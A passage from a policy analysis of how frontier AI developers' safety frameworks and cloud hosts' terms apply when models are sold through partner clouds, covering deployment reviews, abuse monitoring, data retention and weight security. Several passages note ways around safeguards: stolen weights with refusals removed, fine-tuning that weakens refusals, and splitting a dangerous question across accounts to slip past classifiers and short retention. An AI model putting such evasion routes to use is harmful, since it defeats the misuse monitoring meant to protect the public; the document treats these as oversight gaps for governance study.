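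For Astra, OpenAI added encryption of the model's saved copies, tighter access controls and stricter isolation, which it describes as protections for internal development and deployment. OpenAI may have required the same of AWS by contract, but its description doesn't show that it did. Whether AWS has these protections matters more for Astra than for M, because someone who stole Astra's weights could remove its refusals and use the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software.

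### What OpenAI publishes about each channel

OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments", a term it doesn't define. These findings include the tests it ran, the results in each risk area and its reasons for deploying the model. For a model beyond the High threshold, OpenAI also promises information about the safeguards, though it may shorten or redact this information. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, says that OpenAI will publish its findings "with each frontier model release". This wording is clearer about when a report is due, but it ties the report to the model rather than to the channel through which the model is sold.

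OpenAI must therefore publish a report on M on day 0. It releases no new model on day 14, so the announcement requires nothing more. The framework might require more if deployment on the host's cloud counts as a major deployment in its own right. A platform with many thousands of business customers is major in any ordinary sense, but OpenAI has not treated the Bedrock release of Astra as a major deployment.

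OpenAI published the Astra system card on September 3. The card's change log has entries for September 9, 22 and 29, which cover clarifications about alignment tests, corrected scores, two additional models and a new line of always-on agents. The log has no entry for the Bedrock release on September 8. OpenAI adds to a card when it launches a new model or product based on an existing one, so it could have added a section on Bedrock.

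The other recent cards and addenda listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also cover models and products, such as GPT-6 Cyber and ChatGPT Images 2.6, and none has a cloud platform in its title. OpenAI could still discuss hosts inside a card, but its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the Astra card, refers to external deployment as a whole and doesn't mention Azure or Bedrock.

AWS's page for Astra links to OpenAI's safety site, which reports how often the model refuses dangerous requests and explains why OpenAI considers it Critical. Customers have to check AWS's own terms to find out who would investigate suspicious use of Astra on Bedrock.

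## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, where the developer owns the cloud

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines external deployments as model releases "to entities outside of Google", whereas OpenAI promises safeguards before "external deployment" without defining the phrase. Google's definition covers both a business that buys Gemini through Google Cloud and a company that runs Gemini on its own machines. It is less clear which safeguards apply in the second case, because Google wrote many of them for systems and accounts that it controls.

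### Four versions of the framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on April 17, 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that it was still the newest version in late September. Google's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model uses a risk category that version 3.1 introduced, so the company was still applying that version then.

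Earlier versions described the trigger for a review differently. In May 2024, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, said Google's plans for reducing risk should consider where it intended to deploy a model. Version 2.0, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced the following February, required a review before "general availability deployment". In September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, described reviews before "external launches" and extended the process to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Google added a glossary only in version 3.1, which doesn't use the term "general availability".

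The change matters because Google Cloud uses "general availability" as a label for finished products, and a preview can have many users without that label. In November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro still had "preview" in its product name, nine months after Google published its model card. Gemini 4 Neon for cyber became "generally available" on November 23, but only to customers that Google had approved. A rule tied to the label could therefore miss Gemini 3.1 Pro and cover Gemini 4 Neon for cyber.

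Under version 3.1, both are external deployments. An internal deployment is a release restricted to Google employees. Google doesn't define "deployment" or "release" separately, but selling access through a cloud is a release in any ordinary sense.

### The review before release

Google organises the framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model could create a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds protection. The five levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and two degrees of automated AI research. Lower "tracked capability levels" cover significant but less severe harm.

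Google tests a new frontier model against these levels before its first external deployment. If the model reaches a critical level for misuse, the review has four steps:

1. Google develops safeguards, which may include refusal training, monitoring, account enforcement and identity checks, and tests them.
2. It assesses the risk that remains and writes a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level.
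3. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. External deployment can go ahead only if it is.
4. After release, Google may update the safety case as it learns about incidents. Material changes go back for review.

A model that reaches only a tracked level goes through the same process, but without a safety case. Google requires this review only for external deployments when the risk is misuse, but also requires it for high-risk internal deployments when the risk is automated research or misalignment.

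Google doesn't say who sits on the governance function or how much risk is acceptable. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new governance section thin and criticised Google's reliance on internal judgement. That reliance matters for partner clouds because outsiders can't check whether the reviewers considered a particular host.

The rules for later versions of a model are based on its abilities, not on where Google sells it. Google repeats the full capability tests only if a new version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and the change could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. Google Cloud released Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon within nine days in November 2026. Whether each needed the full tests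 depends on how it relates to earlier models and how much its abilities improved.

Adding a cloud therefore doesn't trigger new capability tests, but it may need approval. In step 3, Google refers to "external deployments" in the plural and to the harm that "the proposed external deployment" could cause. This seems to mean that reviewers must have accepted the risk of each deployment, although one decision could cover several channels if the assessment included them all.

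### Limited releases

Google has a lighter process for "low-risk external deployments", which it defines as small, private releases to particular outside groups. Google may skip the full capability tests for these releases if the governance function finds that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a dangerous level. If a model has reached a critical level, the reviewers still need a safety case.

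Google's definition of deployment clearly includes a preview for 20 customers of a cloud host, but Google may test the model less thoroughly in that case. It is unclear whether such a preview counts as public deployment under Anthropic's policy.

Google has already released a powerful model in stages. On September 30, 2026, Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that Google was withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public and giving it to a limited group. Riley's *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026) reported that cybersecurity defenders received it first. Google Cloud made Argon generally available on October 13, according to its release notes.

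The September release was an external deployment under the glossary. It was private, but it is harder to judge whether it was small enough to count as low-risk, because Google gives no maximum number of users and a few organisations could have thousands of employees using the model.

### Consumer apps and the enterprise cloud

The framework names neither the consumer Gemini app nor Vertex AI, the business platform Google now calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and it doesn't distinguish between them. Google operates Vertex AI, but the customers are outside Google and releases there are external deployments. The framework doesn't cover Claude or other outside models that Google hosts, because it defines frontier models by comparison with "other Google models".

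Safeguards can differ even where the framework treats deployments equally. By default, Google Cloud exempts customers with a master agreement from its standard logging of suspicious prompts. In an update on its responsible AI work, Google (2026) describes monitoring for misuse in "our consumer products". A safety case that relies on investigators reading suspicious conversations has to explain what replaces this review for business customers whose conversations Google doesn't log.

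Business customers can also change some models through supervised fine-tuning, which Google Cloud made generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without giving it new abilities, so it wouldn't necessarily trigger new capability tests. OpenAI, by contrast, lists fine-tuning as an example of a significant change in how it deploys a model. Google could still address this in its risk assessment, which may consider how likely someone is to bypass or deactivate the safeguards.

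A cloud customer may also have thousands of users of its own. If one of them breaks the rules, Google might see only the customer's account and have to act against the whole project. Since November 11, resellers and companies whose apps serve many users have been able to attach an anonymous user identifier to each request, so that Google can attribute a violation to one user. The release notes describe the identifiers as optional, so Google may not have one for every user.

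### What model cards and reports cover

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Vertex AI, Google AI Studio and the Gemini API as channels for the same model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* has a similar list. A Vertex AI customer can therefore be confident that the card describes the model sold there.

It is harder to learn how the safeguards differ between channels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has one section on monitoring and account enforcement after launch and another on access for trusted customers. It groups its tests of misuse safeguards by danger, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than by channel. A business customer can learn from the report how well the safeguards work in general, but would also need to read Google Cloud's terms to find out whether Google logs the customer's prompts.

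Google doesn't promise in the framework to publish any of these documents. The disclosure section covers the narrower case of a model that reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Google then "aims" to share relevant information with governments and may consider telling other organisations. Its model cards and safety reports go well beyond this, but Google could leave a channel out of them without breaching the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise some public reporting in their own frameworks.

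### Where Gemini leaves Google's own cloud

Google may run Gemini even when a customer buys it from another company. Under Google Cloud's general terms, a reseller can set the price, send the bills and handle support while Google provides the service. Google can still apply its filters, but if customer data sits under the reseller's part of the account system, Google may process it only as its contract with the reseller allows.

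Oracle's arrangement appears similar. In August 2025, Oracle and Google Cloud announced that Oracle would offer Gemini in Oracle's generative AI service through an integration with Vertex AI. This suggests that Oracle passes requests to Google and doesn't hold a copy of the weights. Google could then filter the traffic, although Oracle would know more about who the customers are.

Google gives up much more control with Google Distributed Cloud, the system it uses to install Gemini in customers' own data centres, including air-gapped ones. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* allow authorised partners to resell or supply the system. In that case "Customer" means the partner, so the organisation whose staff use Gemini may have no direct agreement with Google under those terms.

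In January 2026, Apple and Google said in a joint statement that Apple's next foundation models would be based on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. They also said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own server system. This suggests that Apple will run the resulting models itself, but the reference to Google's cloud technology leaves Google's exact role unclear.

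| Arrangement | Who runs the model | What Google can monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI, bought from Google | Google | Requests, within the limits of the customer's contract |
| Google Cloud, bought from a reseller | Google | Requests, within the limits of the reseller's contract |
| Gemini through Oracle | Probably Google | Probably requests, but Oracle knows the customers |
| Air-gapped Distributed Cloud | The operator of the installation | Nothing remotely |
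| Apple models based on Gemini | Probably Apple | Probably little or nothing on Apple's systems |

All five involve releases to "entities outside of Google", so the definition of external deployment covers them. Under Google's glossary, a version remains the same model if its basic abilities come mainly from the same training run. A model that Apple adapted from Gemini could meet that test, even if Apple argued that it had built its own model. The framework would still apply only if the adapted model was a frontier model, with general abilities close to those of Google's best. A much smaller version for phones might not qualify.

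A release to Apple would also fit poorly in the low-risk category. Google would be releasing the model privately to one organisation, but Apple could then offer it to hundreds of millions of people, so it would make little sense to treat the release as "small scale".

### Monitoring and weight security on someone else's machines

Google doesn't promise to monitor every external deployment. Monitoring is one of the safeguards that a plan "may include", along with account enforcement and fixing jailbreaks. Google promises that the remaining risk will be acceptable, so it can leave out monitoring where other protections are strong enough.

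Google has few options for safeguarding an air-gapped installation. It could supply filters with the software, but it couldn't monitor requests remotely or suspend a user. Someone would also have to carry an update to the site to block each newly discovered jailbreak. Google might reasonably accept these limits for a small number of carefully chosen government customers, since reviewers may consider the scale of a deployment. They would be much harder to justify for a commercial host that sold access to anyone who paid.

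Contracts can fill part of the gap. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives selected defenders access to its cyber models. Google checks an organisation's background before admitting it, and participants must track which employees use the model, require strong logins, and not share or resell access. The framework doesn't generally require similar conditions, so a host's contract would need them only if the risk assessment relied on them.

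Google words its weight-security rule more broadly. A model that reaches a critical misuse level can go ahead if Google has applied the recommended security "to the model weights", which isn't limited to copies in Google's data centres. For biological weapons, Google recommends Security Level 2+, which starts from the second level of RAND's scale and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Possible measures include background checks, insider-risk teams and a round-the-clock security response.

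Many of the people near machines on a customer's premises would work for the customer. Google doesn't define "insider", so the dispute over cloud providers' staff in Anthropic's policy could arise here too. Elsewhere in the framework, Google concludes that its baseline controls, including background checks, deal adequately with misuse by insiders. That conclusion is easiest to defend for Google's own staff, because Google may not have vetted anyone else.

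Google also says it protects models with its "common security infrastructure" and tests security infrastructure "at Google". Neither statement shows that anyone has tested a site outside Google. A defence ministry's sealed facility may be better protected than an ordinary data centre, but Google would need evidence about that facility before relying on its security.

The rule also has exceptions. Google can accept less than the recommended level if it judges the security adequate, for example because other companies apply the same level to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Google must therefore judge a host's security, but it doesn't have to bring every host up to Level 2+.

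### Model M on Vertex AI

Suppose Google releases model M in the Gemini app and its own API on day 0, then offers it on Vertex AI on day 14. M reaches the critical level for biological weapons, so before day 0 Google must complete the tests and the safety case, and its reviewers must accept the remaining risk.

M hasn't changed by day 14, so Google doesn't need to test its abilities again. Google's reviewers need to have accepted the risk of the Vertex AI release, but they could have done so before day 0. If the safety case assumed that Google could investigate suspicious conversations, the reviewers would need to consider customers who are exempt from logging. They would also need to consider fine-tuning if Google planned to offer it for M.

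Google can run the same filters and suspend customers on both Vertex AI and its API. The weights stay in data centres that Google already secures. The framework doesn't require a public report on day 0 or day 14, although Google's usual model card would list Vertex AI as a channel.

### Model M on an outside host

If M instead launches on day 14 on another company's cloud, and the host runs it much as AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, that is also an external deployment. No new capability tests are due, but an approval based on Google running M wouldn't cover this arrangement. The reviewers would need to know whether the host runs Google's filters, who can read the logs, and how quickly the host installs fixes.

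Google could approve the release even if the host offered weaker monitoring. It might argue that M's refusals are strong enough, or that people can already get similar help from other public models with fewer protections. The framework allows both arguments. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed an argument like the second. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own added risk would then be small. But unlike Google, Anthropic had to document how its models would meet its misuse criteria on a partner's cloud.

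Google would also have to assess the security of the host's copies of M. It could require Level 2+ by contract or decide that the host's existing protections were adequate. The framework doesn't oblige Google to inspect the host or tell the public which option it chose.

If M launched on the host's cloud before it appeared in any of Google's own products, that would be its first external deployment, and Google would have to complete the full review beforehand. A private preview for 20 of the host's customers could qualify for the lighter process. The host would still hold a complete copy of M's weights, so limiting the preview to a few users would reduce the risk of misuse much more than the risk of theft.

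## What Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise about other companies' models they host

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each publish a frontier safety framework, and each sells powerful models that other companies trained. None of the three frameworks covers those models when the company only hosts them. Google's, for example, doesn't apply when Google Cloud sells Claude, because Google wrote it for its own models. The hosts deal with outside models mainly through contracts and platform rules, which let them store prompts, look for abuse and suspend customers.

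### Amazon's framework

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025 and promised to revisit it at least once a year, but does not appear to have released a newer version. The framework's central commitment is that Amazon will not deploy "frontier AI models developed by Amazon" that exceed certain thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research without appropriate safeguards.

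If an Amazon model crosses a threshold, the team that tested it must tell senior leaders, who review the safeguards and decide whether the launch can go ahead. Amazon also promises to publish information about its safety tests when it launches a frontier model. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues applied the framework to one of Amazon's own models and tested it for all three dangers. Amazon sells its Nova models on Bedrock, so the framework applies to models on that platform, but only those that Amazon trained.

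OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also on Bedrock. A model crosses Amazon's cyber threshold if it would help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical for cyberattacks, almost certainly has that ability when its safeguards are off. Amazon's framework would have required the company's senior leaders to approve the safeguards before launch if Amazon had trained Astra, but it requires nothing of Amazon here because OpenAI trained the model.

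Some sentences in Amazon's framework don't specify that they apply only to Amazon's own models. For example, "Models may not be publicly released unless safeguards are applied" could, on its own, include Claude. But that sentence comes just after a commitment to test frontier models "developed by Amazon", and the framework doesn't mention models Amazon hosts for others. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report to the OECD, Amazon calls itself "both a developer and deployer of AI" but again concentrates on Nova.

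### Microsoft's framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (updated February 2026) "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". Microsoft uses general benchmarks to screen its most advanced models for early signs of dangerous abilities, and runs deeper tests on any model that shows them. It then rates each danger as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that reduce the risk to medium or low. The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment.

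Microsoft's commitment to screen models probably doesn't cover every outside frontier model on its platform. Microsoft does say it screens "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", which could include the most capable Claude and GPT models, since those laws almost certainly cover them. But it also has a separate rule to screen third-party models that it substantially fine-tunes, and it would hardly need that rule if it already screened every outside frontier model.

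Fine-tuning counts as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. If another company trained model M with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Microsoft would have to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to fine-tune M before the rule applied. If Microsoft didn't know how much computing power went into M, the threshold would default to one third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is 30 times lower. Ordinary hosting involves no fine-tuning by Microsoft, so M would stay outside the framework in either case.

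Microsoft's broader rules for responsible AI probably affect hosted models. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* says the company's revised standard applies across the "models, platforms, and applications we develop and deploy", and Foundry is one of those platforms. Microsoft also reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, but that total doesn't show whether Microsoft checked any outside model for dangers such as biological-weapons risks before listing it.

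### The joint Microsoft and OpenAI board

Microsoft once described a more direct role in reviewing another company's models. According to Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*, Microsoft told the UK government in October 2023 that it and OpenAI had jointly defined capability thresholds. Models that reached a threshold would be reviewed "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". The companies carried out these reviews through a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose work included finding out what a model could do.

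"Downstream deployment" most naturally includes offering an OpenAI model on Azure. On that reading, Microsoft and OpenAI would have examined the listing together, but neither company promises to do this in its current framework.

It is unclear whether the board still exists. Microsoft doesn't mention it in the 2026 framework and leaves deployment decisions to its own executives. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves those decisions to OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal group. The board might continue under a private agreement, but outsiders can't rely on it as a check on new releases. OpenAI now also sells its models through Amazon and Google, and a board shared with Microsoft would struggle to review how those two companies serve them.

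### How the three clouds handle abuse

How much data AWS keeps on Bedrock depends on the model. Customers choose a retention setting, and AWS blocks requests to any model that requires more retention than the customer allows. According to AWS, Claude Opus 4.8 requires none, so AWS doesn't keep the model's prompts and answers even when a customer's setting would permit it.

The most capable models have stricter rules. For OpenAI's models, except a few open-weight ones, AWS automatically analyses the traffic that its classifiers flag and keeps it for up to 30 days. For Claude's Fable models, AWS keeps all traffic, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. Elsewhere AWS says more broadly that this human review is possible "on any request". It doesn't pass the stored data to either developer.

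The difference matters when five accounts each ask part of a dangerous question and no single part triggers a classifier. Two weeks later, AWS can still compare their prompts if they used Fable, but has no prompts to compare if they used Astra.

Google Cloud customers must accept its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* before they use the strongest of other companies' models. The addendum lets Google store prompts and answers outside the customer's account for up to 30 days, analyse them automatically and, where necessary, have staff read them. If a reseller's customer hasn't accepted Google's terms, the reseller's contract must impose equivalent duties and let Google enforce them.

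According to Google Cloud, these rules apply to every version of Claude Fable and Mythos and to OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. They apply to recent Opus and Sonnet models only when a customer uses them through Anthropic's programme for verified cybersecurity work. Google logs all traffic for the models on the list, so the five accounts using Astra would leave a record on Google Cloud but not on Bedrock. The companies' documentation doesn't show whether OpenAI asked for this difference or the hosts chose it.

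Google therefore monitors Fable and Astra more closely than ordinary Gemini models, for which it logs only suspicious prompts. A host can apply its platform's strictest monitoring to a model that its own framework doesn't cover. The addendum also overrides anything the customer agreed to earlier.

It is less clear what Anthropic sees on Google Cloud. Google tells customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Google Cloud says model providers also run automated tools on the logged data, so both statements could be true if Anthropic's software analyses the logs inside Google's cloud.

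On Microsoft Foundry, the rules depend on who sells the model. For models that Azure sells directly, which include OpenAI's, Microsoft says its staff analyse prompts and answers for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a breach of its terms. Customers with a dedicated Microsoft account team may apply to change this monitoring. For Claude, which Anthropic operates there, Microsoft says Anthropic also processes the data. Microsoft plays a much smaller part in detecting misuse of Claude than AWS does on Bedrock.

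InfoQ (2026) reported in July that flagged Claude data could leave Azure for review by Anthropic's safety staff, even if the customer had chosen Azure hosting. But according to Anthropic's documentation, flagged content stays on Azure, so the arrangement may have changed since July.

| Model and platform | What the operator stores by default | Who may read it | Who approves zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
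| Claude Fable on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS describes only automated analysis | AWS, in coordination with OpenAI |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff; Google also requires sharing with Anthropic for Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra on Google Cloud | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff | OpenAI |
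| Claude Fable on Microsoft Foundry | All traffic, at least 30 days | A small group of Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic |

The last column shows that developers have more influence than the rest of the table suggests. On Google Cloud, for example, a customer's account team must ask OpenAI to approve zero retention, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. OpenAI therefore decides which customers Google may exempt from logging, even though Google holds the logs. If OpenAI agrees, Google stops keeping the customer's prompts and answers for abuse monitoring, and the customer no longer has to accept the addendum. An approval for OpenAI's own API doesn't carry over to Google Cloud.

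### Changes in 2026

Bedrock's requirement to share Fable data with Anthropic lasted at most about three months. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that the requirement had turned Bedrock from a neutral broker into a "passthrough". Microsoft reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's retention rule (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*, 2026).

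AWS had dropped the sharing requirement by the start of September, when it began selling Fable 5.1. Customers' objections probably contributed. Anthropic said that month that letting another firm hold their data was a lot of work for many companies, because they had to notify their own customers and update contracts.

Google, by contrast, gave developers a larger part in monitoring. In August, Google Cloud listed no OpenAI models under its stricter rules and named only itself as running the automated investigations. By late November, it had added OpenAI's flagship models and said that model providers investigated too.

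### Claude Fable on Bedrock

Claude Fable on Bedrock is an example of how a developer's promises combine with a host's. The comparison below uses Anthropic's current policy and product terms, Amazon's framework, and AWS's rules for Bedrock.

| Question | Anthropic | Amazon and AWS | Who accepts the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release: is there testing and approval? | Assesses its models and reviews major contracts, but has no clear rule for adding a model to an existing host | Promises tests and approval only for models Amazon developed | One for the model (Anthropic); neither clearly for the listing |
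| Safeguards: do misuse protections apply? | Says its classifiers, enforcement and retention rules follow the model | Stores traffic, may review it and may suspend customers | Both, mainly through product terms |
| Security: does anyone promise to protect the weights there? | Promises to maintain ASL-3 protections, which included equivalent controls at partners | Promises specific protection only for Amazon's models, but describes controls that apply across AWS | One (Anthropic) |
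| Reporting: do public reports cover Bedrock? | Promises Risk Reports on publicly deployed models, but no separate account of each cloud | Promises to publish safety tests only for Amazon's models | One for the model (Anthropic); neither for the monitoring on Bedrock |

AWS has sometimes done more for a release than Amazon's framework requires. Bedrock stopped offering Fable 5 for a time in mid-2026. The day before the model returned, AWS published *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, in which its security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote that the company's AI red team had worked with Anthropic to improve the model's protections. She also wrote that "when releasing models", AWS considers its responsibilities to the internet and society as well as to its customers.

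This suggests that AWS regards a Bedrock listing as a release and accepts some responsibility for it. But Herzog set no threshold for models to meet and did not promise to repeat the exercise for the next model. For problems discovered after the release, she pointed to Anthropic's commitments on responding to reports.

There is good evidence that some of Anthropic's safeguards work on Bedrock. When Fable 5 launched, AWS told customers that Opus 4.8 would answer harmful prompts about subjects like biology and cybersecurity instead, at Opus prices, so something must check the prompts and redirect them. Customers can observe the redirection, but they can't tell whether AWS installs an improved classifier as soon as Anthropic has one.

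If AWS suspends a customer for using Fable on Bedrock to seek help with a pathogen, its published terms don't oblige it to tell Anthropic, so the ban may not carry over to Anthropic's API. AWS would also find it hard to reconstruct an attempt spread over several months, because it keeps the data for only 30 days.

Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers agree that Anthropic may retain and review their use of its most capable models, including use through a cloud platform. AWS no longer shares that data with Anthropic, so Anthropic can't see the Bedrock conversations that the terms allow it to review.

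In the same terms, Anthropic tells customers that it is "not responsible for Marketplace Platforms", such as Bedrock. The clause limits what customers can demand of Anthropic but doesn't cancel its safety policy. Still, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for Bedrock, and Amazon's framework doesn't cover the Anthropic models hosted there.

Amazon describes many security controls that should protect Claude's weights as well as those of Amazon's own models. The people who build and run its data centres have no access to the software that runs there. Amazon screens anyone who enters, monitors them by video, and keeps the access records for at least ten years. The machines that run AI models use the Nitro system, which keeps operators out. These measures would make theft difficult for a technician acting alone. They are less reassuring in Habryka's scenario, in which a senior executive approves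 the theft, because Amazon itself decides who gets access.

### Whether contracts fill the gap

The hosts can reasonably defend leaving other companies' models out of their frameworks. The developer has already tested the model and knows it best, so more testing by each host would be expensive and might find little. The host deals directly with the customer, under a contract that lets it act quickly when something goes wrong.

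The contracts impose real obligations. AWS tells customers to confirm that the developer's acceptable-use policy allows their project before they build it. The developer can grant exceptions to some of the restrictions but not others. AWS says Bedrock may automatically check for violations of both the developer's policy and AWS's own. Google Cloud says customers on standard terms must also answer questions about their company and intended use to use Fable 5 on its platform. Amazon's framework contains nothing as specific about who may use a model.

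But these contracts mainly bind the customer. AWS says it "may" use automated detection and "may" suspend access, so it has the right to act but doesn't promise to. An acceptable-use policy won't deter someone who wants to build a weapon, so the protection depends on whether the host detects the misuse and responds.

A more serious weakness is that the hosts' monitoring depends heavily on what developers ask for. AWS says it has people review content only for models whose developer requires it. Anthropic required it for Fable, and AWS now does it. If another developer didn't require it, AWS could sell that developer's model without human review of customers' prompts, even if the model were just as dangerous. A host's own framework would be most useful in this case, because it could set a minimum that didn't depend on the developer. The defence that developers have already done the testing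 also fails if a developer tests badly.

Developers and hosts may privately agree to stronger duties. Anthropic's 2025 statement about partners' security controls suggests that some terms of this kind exist. But the companies don't publish those contracts, and outsiders can't enforce them.

Customers can check some of the hosts' claims about storage. On Bedrock, they can look up which retention settings a model accepts. For Fable 5, the list includes zero retention only if the account has special approval. Google Cloud shows a banner when zero retention is active. On Azure, an account's technical settings show whether Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, confirmed this by testing the procedure.

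These checks only cover whether the host keeps data. They can't show whether anyone reads the flagged prompts, how quickly a host acts on them, or how much misuse it misses. A host could answer some of these questions by publishing how many accounts it investigates and suspends for each model, but the monitoring terms for Bedrock and Google Cloud don't require that.

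## Meta, xAI, Mistral and Cohere: hosted models, private installations and open weights

Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave other companies' models out of their frameworks, so the protection of a hosted model depends largely on what its developer has promised. When someone else runs its models, Cohere says the customer is responsible for monitoring. Mistral, a French developer, says its usage policy no longer applies in that situation. Meta and xAI, the developer of Grok, name no cloud host in their frameworks.

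Meta and Mistral also publish the weights of some models. Any cloud company can then serve such a model without the developer's help, and the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw it.

### Meta's five kinds of deployment

On April 7, 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the company's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Meta rates each frontier model's risk before safeguards as moderate or lower, high, or critical. It changed its instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which allows a release once safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Meta also widened the high-risk category. According to its change log, the main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, rather than whether it would "uniquely enable" one.

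Meta is the only one of these four companies to define deployment in detail.

| Kind of deployment | Who gets the model | Does sale through a host fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Only Meta's personnel | No |
| Limited deployment | A limited set of "vetted and trustworthy" outside parties | Only a small preview |
| Controlled deployment | A small percentage of product users, before a wider release | Probably not |
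| Closed release | Users of "Meta products", widely, without open weights | Only if the host's service counts as a Meta product |
| Open release | Outsiders, who receive the weights for research or development | The host can serve the model without asking Meta |

Suppose Meta sells model M through its own API from day 0, and a host starts running it for any business on day 14. The host's offer is a deployment, because Meta's general definition covers any way it chooses to "give access to our models". Meta must therefore have adequate safeguards for the offer if M is high-risk. Meta lists five kinds of deployment, but says only that deployment "may include" them. None fits this case well. Closed release is the nearest, because Meta uses it for models that are widely available without open weights. In a blog post about the new framework, Meta also said that its standards apply to open models,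 controlled API access and closed models.

The classification matters most for reporting. Meta promises a public "preparedness report" for each closed or open release, but not for a limited deployment. A preview for 20 vetted customers of a host would not need one, although the report on the later wide release would have to include findings from the preview. On day 14, Meta would have to update its report on M only if the new channel "materially alters" the earlier risk assessment. Meta's examples of such a change are a major incident and a move from closed to open weights.

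Meta's approval process focuses on the model. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves M after an assessment that considers the planned deployments, so one approval could cover both the API and the host if both were in the plan. If Meta added the host later, its mandatory risk review for "new launches across the company" might still apply.

Meta promises to monitor for malicious cyber use "across our products", which may exclude a service that a host runs. Its security rule, which isn't limited to Meta's products, requires it to tighten access to a high-risk model's weights and protect them from theft. Meta could hardly do that if it ignored a host's copy.

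### xAI's safeguards and Grok on another company's cloud

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on June 30 and borrows terminology from the EU's Code of Practice. The previous version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dates from December and was xAI's answer to California's law.

In the current version, xAI promises to proceed with "the making available on the market" of a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Selling Grok through a host makes it available on the market in any ordinary sense, so this promise covers partner clouds. However, a new host doesn't clearly require a new evaluation. One trigger for a new evaluation is a riskier integration "into xAI's systems", which don't include a host's platform. A broader trigger applies when xAI has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risk have materially changed,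 which could be the case if the new host had no filters.

The specific safeguards are harder to extend to a model run by another host. xAI describes safety training, system prompts and filters as safeguards it puts "into our models", but only the training is part of the weights. A host would therefore have to run the filters and supply the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's request.

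xAI's emergency measures depend even more on its own servers. If someone is using "xAI systems" in a serious incident, xAI may revoke the user's access, and it may temporarily shut down the relevant system. On a host-operated cloud, xAI would need the host's cooperation for either step.

xAI appears to have considered other channels, since it says its safeguards take account of a model's "release and distribution strategy" and it accepts incident reports from "downstream providers". These providers may be companies that build products on Grok, and xAI doesn't require them to monitor anyone. Most likely, xAI must keep the overall risk acceptable wherever it sells Grok, but hasn't promised that any safeguard beyond the training will be present on a partner's cloud.

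xAI says it will maintain a documented security goal naming the attackers it aims to resist, including insiders and state-sponsored groups. That list is broader than the one in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which left out state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. But xAI doesn't say whether a host's staff count as insiders. It promises to document the results of its risk assessments but doesn't promise to publish them, so a host's customers may never learn how xAI assessed the risks of offering its models through that host.

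### Cohere's division of responsibility

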